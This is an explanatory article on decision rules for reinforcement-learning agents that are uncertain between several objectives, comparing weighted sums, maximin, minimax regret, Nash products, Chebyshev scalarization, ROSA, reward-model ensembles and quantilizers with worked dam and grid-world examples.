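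The agents had to complete a simple task on a grid without causing side effects, such as delivering bottles without leaving dropped ones behind, passing through doors without leaving them open, or moving a box out of the way without pushing it into a corner. The researchers applied the transformation to each objective's estimated future total and added the results. They compared this method with a plain sum and with a threshold rule that first secures an acceptable safety score and then maximises performance on the task.

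The table shows the agents' average scores during training. The second column of results comes from a plain sum with the safety objective multiplied by 100.

| Task | Plain sum | Plain sum, safety × 100 | Loss-averse | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 27.4 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Box | −15.0 | 10.9 | −10.3 | 10.8 |

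The loss-averse agent clearly beat the plain sum on three tasks. But a plain sum with a larger safety weight came close to it on every task except the box task, where it did far better. This makes sense because the overall score is itself a weighted sum that counts one unit of safety as 10 to 50 units of task performance. The curve seems to have compensated mainly for a safety weight that was too low. After training, the best of the new transformations and the threshold rule performed almost equally well.

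The loss-averse agent was also sensitive to units. Multiplying the safety objective by 100 lowered the agent's score on the breakable bottles task from 6.5 to −3.5. The agent also lost its advantage over the threshold rule on that task when the transformation was applied to each reward separately instead of to the estimated totals.

Another of their transformations leaves task performance linear and squares the safety penalty. They suggest using it for *homeostatic* objectives, which have a target level, such as a comfortable temperature, and penalise deviations in either direction. An agent with such objectives gains nothing by exceeding a target, and it spreads a shortage across its objectives. Suppose two objectives each need 3 units, only 4 are available, and the weights are 60% and 40%. Minimising the weighted sum of squared deviations gives the first objective 2.2 units and the second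 1.8. If the penalty were proportional to the deviation instead, the first would get its full 3 units and the second only 1.

Squaring makes deviations smaller than 1 count for less, so this transformation also depends on units. At the original scale, the agent with squared penalties did no better than the agent using the plain sum on any of the four tasks. When the safety objective was multiplied by ten, the squared-penalty agent's score rose from 1.4 to 6.3 on the breakable bottles task and from −15.0 to 10.9 on the box task.

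## Decision rules that favour the middle

A designer can also keep the objectives and replace the weighted sum with another rule. The dam's four gate policies, with value vectors (10, 0), (8, 5), (5, 8) and (0, 10), can be used to compare rules. At equal credences the weighted sum already selects one of the two middle policies, but at 80% credence in irrigation it selects (10, 0), which leaves the shore unprotected.

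### Maximin

*Maximin* ranks each policy by its lowest score and selects the policy whose lowest score is highest:

maximise min(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ).

The formula does not use credences. The two middle policies guarantee at least 5 on both objectives, while the extremes guarantee only 0. If the district may randomise, a fair coin toss between the middle policies gives an expected score of 6.5 on each objective. No lottery over the four policies can guarantee a higher expected score on both objectives, because no policy's two scores add up to more than 13.

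Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot maximise a minimum directly, because a minimum is not a sum of rewards. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) instead maximise an extra variable c, subject to every objective's expected return being at least c. Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. They also show that the maximin value equals the best weighted sum when an opponent chooses the weights to make that sum as small as possible. In the dam example, the opponent would choose equal weights, where the best weighted sum is 6.5.

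Knowing these weights is not enough to find the maximin policy. At equal weights, the two middle gate policies tie with every mixture of them, and an optimizer that picks either one guarantees only 5. Park and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses each turn between actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At equal weights, each extreme action is worth 1.5 and the moderate one is worth 1. Always taking the same extreme action earns nothing on the other objective, while choosing between the two at random earns an expected 1.5 per turn on each. Park and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, which makes the right mixture the unique optimum. At a bonus strength of 0.1, the agent takes each extreme action 49.8% of the time and the moderate one 0.3% of the time.

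So maximin balances expected scores but may never use a moderate action. An agent that acts only once and needs a balanced outcome should instead maximise the expected value of its lowest score, which is 1 for the moderate action and 0 for the others.

A more serious fault is that maximin ignores how much is lost on other objectives to raise the lowest score. Suppose the only options are (10, 1) and (2, 2). Maximin selects (2, 2) even if the first objective has 99% credence, losing 8 points on that objective to gain 1 on the second. The weighted sum selects (10, 1) whenever that credence is above 11%.

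### Minimax regret

A policy's *regret* under a candidate objective is the best achievable score on that objective minus the policy's own score. *Minimax regret* selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise max(V₁* − V₁, …, Vₙ* − Vₙ),

where Vᵢ* is the best achievable score on objective i. The best score on each of the dam's objectives is 10, so the extreme policies have a maximum regret of 10 and the middle ones have 5. The coin toss between the middle policies reduces it to 3.5. Maximin and minimax regret agree here because the two objectives have the same maximum. They disagree about (10, 1) and (2, 2), whose maximum regrets are 1 and 8. Minimax regret selects (10, 1), or, if lotteries are available, gives it a chance of eight in nine.

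*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to an agent that knows only a range for each reward. If the agent's policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever rewards within the ranges are correct. Maximin is more conservative because it judges each policy under the worst possible rewards, even if no policy could do well under them. The agent also uses the regret calculation to choose what to ask its user. It asks whether a particular reward is at least some amount, and the answer narrows that reward's range. Regan and Boutilier found that this could produce near-optimal policies while most of the reward function was still imprecise.

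Adding a constant to an objective changes no regrets, but it can change the maximin policy. Minimax regret still depends on the objectives' units, and options that nobody would choose can affect it. Suppose the district could also keep the lake almost empty, with a value vector of (0, 12). The largest regret of (8, 5) rises to 7, while that of (5, 8) stays at 5, which breaks the tie between them. The best lottery was an even mixture of the two, but now it gives (5, 8) a chance of five in six and (8, 5) a chance of one in six, even though the almost empty lake still has no chance of being chosen.

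When only the rewards are uncertain and the list of candidates is finite, minimax regret is also a linear programme for an agent that may randomise. If the candidates disagree about how the world works, finding even one best policy without randomness or memory is NP-hard, as Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. A common shortcut is to average the possible environments and optimise for the average. In a simulated taxi task, the shortcut's policy had a maximum regret of 35.4, compared with 12.5 for the policy their search found. This result does not measure the weighted sum's performance, because the weighted sum averages a policy's scores, while the shortcut averages transition probabilities.

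Lutz and colleagues also consider a decision maker who prepares several policies and chooses among them after learning the true environment. In every set of problems they tested, preparing a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, and in two sets it eliminated regret. The dam's managers could likewise prepare both extreme policies and have no regret if they learned which objective was right before the winter, so a compromise is useful only if they learn this too late.

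### The Nash product and generalised means

The *Nash product* multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With credences p and 1 − p, the rule is to maximise

V₁^p × V₂^(1−p).

At equal credences, the Nash product ranks policies by V₁ × V₂, which is 0 for the extreme gate policies, 40 for the middle ones and 42.25 for a coin toss between the middle ones. At 80% credence in irrigation, the Nash product selects (8, 5), while the weighted sum selects (10, 0). At 90%, the Nash product selects an even lottery between those two policies, with expected scores of (9, 2.5). The lottery's expected true score is 8.35, compared with 9 for (10, 0).

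The Nash product has the unusual advantage of working without a common unit. Doubling every flood-safety score multiplies all the products by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Moving the zero point can change the ranking, as it can with logarithmic scores.

Because anything multiplied by zero is zero, a policy that leaves any candidate with nothing gets the lowest possible rating. If flood safety has 1% credence and lotteries are allowed, the rule gives flood safety an expected score of 0.25 and lowers the expected true score by only about 0.1. Without lotteries, the rule has to select (8, 5), which lowers the expected true score by 1.93 to protect a candidate that is almost certainly wrong.

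The weighted sum, the Nash product and maximin all belong to one family, the *generalised means* or *p-means*. If cᵢ is the credence in objective i, the mean with exponent r is

(c₁V₁^r + … + cₙVₙ^r)^(1/r).

When the exponent r is 1, the formula gives the weighted sum, which economists call utilitarian. As r approaches 0, it becomes the Nash product, and as r approaches minus infinity, it becomes maximin, the egalitarian end of the family. Applied to policies' average scores, the formula ranks them in the same order as the diminishing-returns curves with g = 1 − r. The table uses equal credences and includes the automatic controller, which scores (6, 6).

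| Exponent r | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (8, 5) or (5, 8) | Controller | Coin toss between (8, 5) and (5, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 5.00 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| 0 (Nash product) | 0.00 | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| −5 | 0.00 | 5.64 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 0.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.50 |

If the district rules out lotteries, the controller is the best option when the exponent is below about −2, although it is not the best under any weighted sum. If the district allows lotteries, the coin toss is at least as good as every other option at every exponent.

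A designer who adopts this family still has to choose an exponent. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, suggest preparing a small portfolio of policies that covers all exponents from minus infinity to 1. Their algorithm finds the best policy for a very low exponent, then raises the exponent until that policy might fall below a chosen fraction of the optimum. It then adds the best policy for the new exponent and repeats the process. This works because a policy's generalised mean never falls as the exponent rises, so checking the two ends of an interval covers every exponent between them.

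In a simulation of disaster aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods, a portfolio of three policies achieved at least 94% of the optimum at every exponent tested, and a portfolio of four achieved 99.8%. Four policies picked at random achieved only 61%. For a health programme in India that decides which mothers should receive phone calls, a single policy achieved 92% and two achieved 98%. For a simulated taxi, larger portfolios did not always do better: three policies achieved 97%, eight achieved 87% and ten achieved 99%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop at eight to randomness in training.

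These percentages are relative to the best policy in a fixed collection that the researchers had trained, so the true optimum may be higher. They still suggest that the exact exponent often matters little for total welfare. It can matter to particular groups, though, since the policies in the health portfolio favoured different ages and levels of education.

### Chebyshev scalarization

*Chebyshev scalarization* measures how far each score falls short of a reference point z, which is usually at or slightly above the best score on each objective. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

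minimise max(w₁(z₁ − V₁), …, wₙ(zₙ − Vₙ)).

Chebyshev scalarization is minimax regret when the reference point consists of the best achievable scores and the weights are equal. With z at (10, 10), the controller falls short by 4 on both objectives, while each of the four gate policies falls short by at least 5 on one of them. Chebyshev scalarization therefore selects the controller, which lies in a dent when the district rules out lotteries. Other weights select other options. For example, (8, 5) has shortfalls of 2 and 5, so weights in the ratio 5 to 2 make its weighted shortfalls equal, and it becomes the best choice.

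Choosing a point in a dent can sacrifice a lot, because some lottery over other options has higher expected scores. The rule is useful for reaching such points only if the agent cannot randomise or needs a balanced result from every run.

The basic formula can also rate two options equally when one is better. Relative to (10, 10), the options (6, 6) and (6, 8) have the same largest shortfall, although the second dominates the first. A lexicographic version breaks such ties with a second criterion. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* to balance revenue or another benefit against two kinds of fairness: whether a policy treats groups alike and whether the groups end up with similar outcomes. They chose it because weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when the set of allowed policies is not convex. On insurance and business-training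 data, the method improved both kinds of fairness with a modest loss of revenue. The competing methods typically pursued only one kind, so part of the improvement may come from adding the second as an objective.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* compared Chebyshev scalarization with the weighted sum, using Q-learning, and found mixed results. In the first environment, a submarine collects treasure, and more valuable treasure takes longer to reach. The frontier is dented and has ten Pareto-optimal solutions. The weighted sum found only the two extremes, and Chebyshev scalarization found those and one compromise.

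In the second environment, an agent collects three types of object in four rooms, and the shape of the frontier is unknown. Across 64 sets of weights, the weighted sum found 12 solutions and Chebyshev scalarization found nine. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of solutions dominates. It was 71 for the weighted sum and 49 for Chebyshev scalarization. Chebyshev scalarization tended to find more varied solutions but had difficulty finding any that scored highly on all three objectives.

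Part of the difficulty is that Q-learning builds its estimates by adding rewards one step at a time, but the largest shortfall of a total is not a sum of shortfalls at each step. So an action that looks best now may not lead to the best total. Q-learning with this rule is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy and, as with the weighted sum, it sometimes lost good solutions during training.

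Recent work with neural networks differs on whether to use the rule. *GraphAllocBench* uses a smooth version for its dented frontiers, replacing the maximum with an approximation that also takes into account objectives other than the current worst. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* keeps the weighted sum on the grounds that non-linear rules can make training unstable when objectives conflict, though it does not present this as an experimental finding.

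Its own method applies proximal policy optimisation's limit on updates to each objective separately, and only then weights and combines them, so opposing signals cancel out less. Hypervolume was 2.5 times that of the best competing method on a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, and about 13% higher on a one-legged robot. The weighted sum's poor coverage in such tasks can therefore come from the training procedure, in which case changing the decision rule would not address the cause.

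### Rewarding the best of several responses

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule for systems that can produce several responses to the same request. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, call it ROSA, for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions". In its main version, the system samples n responses and one reward function, drawn according to its credence. The score is the reward of the best response under that function, and training maximises the average score:

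E[max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ))],

where R is the sampled reward function and Y₁ to Yₙ are the responses.

Suppose one response earns 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, and another response earns the reverse. The first function has credence p, and the system gives the first response with probability s. With two samples, at least one is the first response with probability 1 − (1 − s)², and at least one is the second with probability 1 − s². The average score is

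p(1 − (1 − s)²) + (1 − p)(1 − s²).

The slope of the score in s is 2p(1 − s) − 2(1 − p)s, which is zero when s = p, so the optimal probabilities equal the credences. With 60% credence in the first response, giving it with 60% probability scores 0.76, compared with 0.60 for always giving it.

This match holds only for two reward functions and two samples. With two reward functions and n samples, the ratio of the two probabilities is the credence odds raised to the power 1/(n − 1), so the split approaches 50/50 as n grows. At 60% credence, the first response has a probability of 55% with three samples and 51% with eight. With two samples and three mutually exclusive reward functions at 60%, 30% and 10%, the formula of GX-Chen and colleagues gives probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0%, so even this rule can exclude an unlikely candidate.

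ROSA diversifies over specialised responses rather than searching for a moderate one. Suppose a third response earns 0.55 under both of two equally likely reward functions. Maximising the weighted sum would always select it, since each specialised response averages only 0.50. With two samples, the best policy under ROSA gives each specialised response 45% of the time and the moderate one 10%. If the moderate response earned 0.8 under both functions, its share would rise to 60%.

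Choosing responses in proportion to the credences suits a user who can look at several and keep the best. If the user sees only one, this rule gives a lower expected reward than always giving the more probable response, unless the specialised responses tie, as they do at equal credences.

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a tiny network on two opposite reward functions. One rewarded strings of numbers that all had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded strings with the opposite parity. The two rewards averaged zero for every output, so the network learned nothing from training on the average. With ROSA, it learned to produce both kinds of string.

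They then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with four reward functions. Each rewarded only correct answers within a different range of lengths, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Training on the average reward produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters. The ROSA model produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate.

### Pessimistic reward models

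In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues compared ROSA with *reward-model ensembles*. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, which may make different mistakes. A cautious developer can train on the lowest score, or on the average score minus the standard deviation. Both rules penalise responses that the models disagree about. Coste and colleagues proposed them in 2024 as a defence against over-optimising an imperfect reward model.

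An ensemble rule judges each response separately, unlike maximin over policies, so it can favour a moderate response even when that response lies in a dent. If the options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), both ensemble rules assign each extreme a value of 0 and the moderate response a value of 0.45. A coin toss between the extremes also has a value of 0 under these rules, because both possible outcomes do.

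The experiment gave each mathematics problem a panel of eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer. A response earned 1 from each judge whose answer it matched, and the model did not know which judges were right. At all three levels of noise, ROSA was more robust than training on the average or on either ensemble rule. Models trained with ROSA also did better on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when they could make several attempts.

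This was a very hard test for the pessimistic rules. Every response had a lowest score of 0, because the mistaken judges rejected correct answers and the correct judges rejected incorrect ones, so the model could learn nothing from the minimum. With three correct judges, a correct answer had an average score of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gave about −0.11, which is lower than the 0 given to an answer that every judge rejected. In general, this subtraction ranks a response above a universally rejected one only if more than half the judges accept it.

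Ensembles are better suited to reward models that are mostly right and make occasional, unrelated errors. If eight models rate an ordinary reply at 0.8, and seven of them rate a strange reply at 0.5 while one wrongly rates it at 5, the strange reply has the higher average (1.06 against 0.8) but the lower minimum (0.5 against 0.8). Using the minimum protects less if the models learned from the same data and share mistakes, because they may all overrate the strange reply.

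### The case against worst-case rules

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that averaging over candidate objectives is better than preparing for the worst of them. One reason is that a worst-case rule lets a single implausible candidate determine the choice, as when 1% credence was enough to make (2, 2) beat (10, 1). A long list of candidates makes this more likely. If the list contains an objective and its exact opposite, maximin selects whatever leaves both at zero. In the earlier conflict between flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, where spending b scores √b and −√b respectively, maximin spends nothing and minimax regret spends a quarter of the available budget, regardless of the credence in each view.

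Armstrong also argues that any good reason for caution can go into the Bayesian sum. If losing some feature would be a disaster, the candidate objectives should include that steep loss. If the simplest candidates tend to be wrong, the designer should give them less credence. Once the sum includes everything the designer knows, further pessimism can only lower the expected true score.

That argument assumes that the credences are sound and do not depend on the agent's choice. The second assumption fails when there is an adversary. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors and has 51% credence that a burglar will use the front. Maximising the expected score means always watching the front door, and a burglar who notices will use the back. Choosing a door at random each night catches the burglar half the time. A Bayesian guard would reach the same policy by including the burglar's reaction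 in the model, so Armstrong's argument still holds if the guard can predict that reaction. A designer faces a similar problem, because they may not be able to predict how a powerful search will exploit errors in a learned objective.

Wrong credences violate the first assumption. If flood safety deserves 50% credence but the designer gives it 1%, the weighted sum selects (10, 0). Maximin doesn't use credences, so the error doesn't affect it, and its coin toss still has an expected score of 6.5 on flood safety. Neither approach protects an objective missing from the list.

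A designer who partly trusts the credences can instead compare options by their lowest weighted sum over a range of credences. Suppose the credence in irrigation is between 70% and 90%. The lowest weighted sum is 7.0 for (10, 0) and 7.1 for (8, 5), so this rule selects (8, 5), although the weighted sum at 80% favours (10, 0). An extremely implausible candidate objective has little influence under this rule, because no credence in the range gives it much weight. For example, if the credence in the first objective is between 95% and 99%, the rule selects (10, 1) over (2, 2).

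### Limiting the optimizer

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard a system optimises its objective without changing the objective. The designer specifies a base distribution of ordinary plans, such as the gate schedules that human operators might choose. The quantilizer ranks these plans by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction f of the distribution.

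With f at 10%, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If human operators would choose a disastrous schedule once in 100,000 times, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000, even if the objective wrongly rates it as the best. An ordinary maximiser would then choose it every time. The guarantee depends on disasters being rare in the base distribution, but it doesn't require a list of them.

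A quantilizer does not itself favour compromises. Suppose the objectives have credences of 51% and 49%, and the ordinary plans are spread evenly along a flat frontier from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The top tenth of the plans all lie near the first end, with average scores of (0.95, 0.05). If the plans instead came from human operators who always gave irrigation between 40% and 60% of the total, the top tenth would average (0.59, 0.41), but that balance would come from the operators' habits.

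Making f smaller allows stronger optimisation but weakens the guarantee in proportion. Repeated decisions weaken it much faster. If the system picks separately from the top tenth at each of six steps, some sequences of actions can become a million times as likely as before, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a disaster that operators would cause once in 100,000 runs. Ranking complete six-step plans and picking once keeps the increase to at most tenfold, but the system must commit to the whole plan, including its responses to new information, before it begins.
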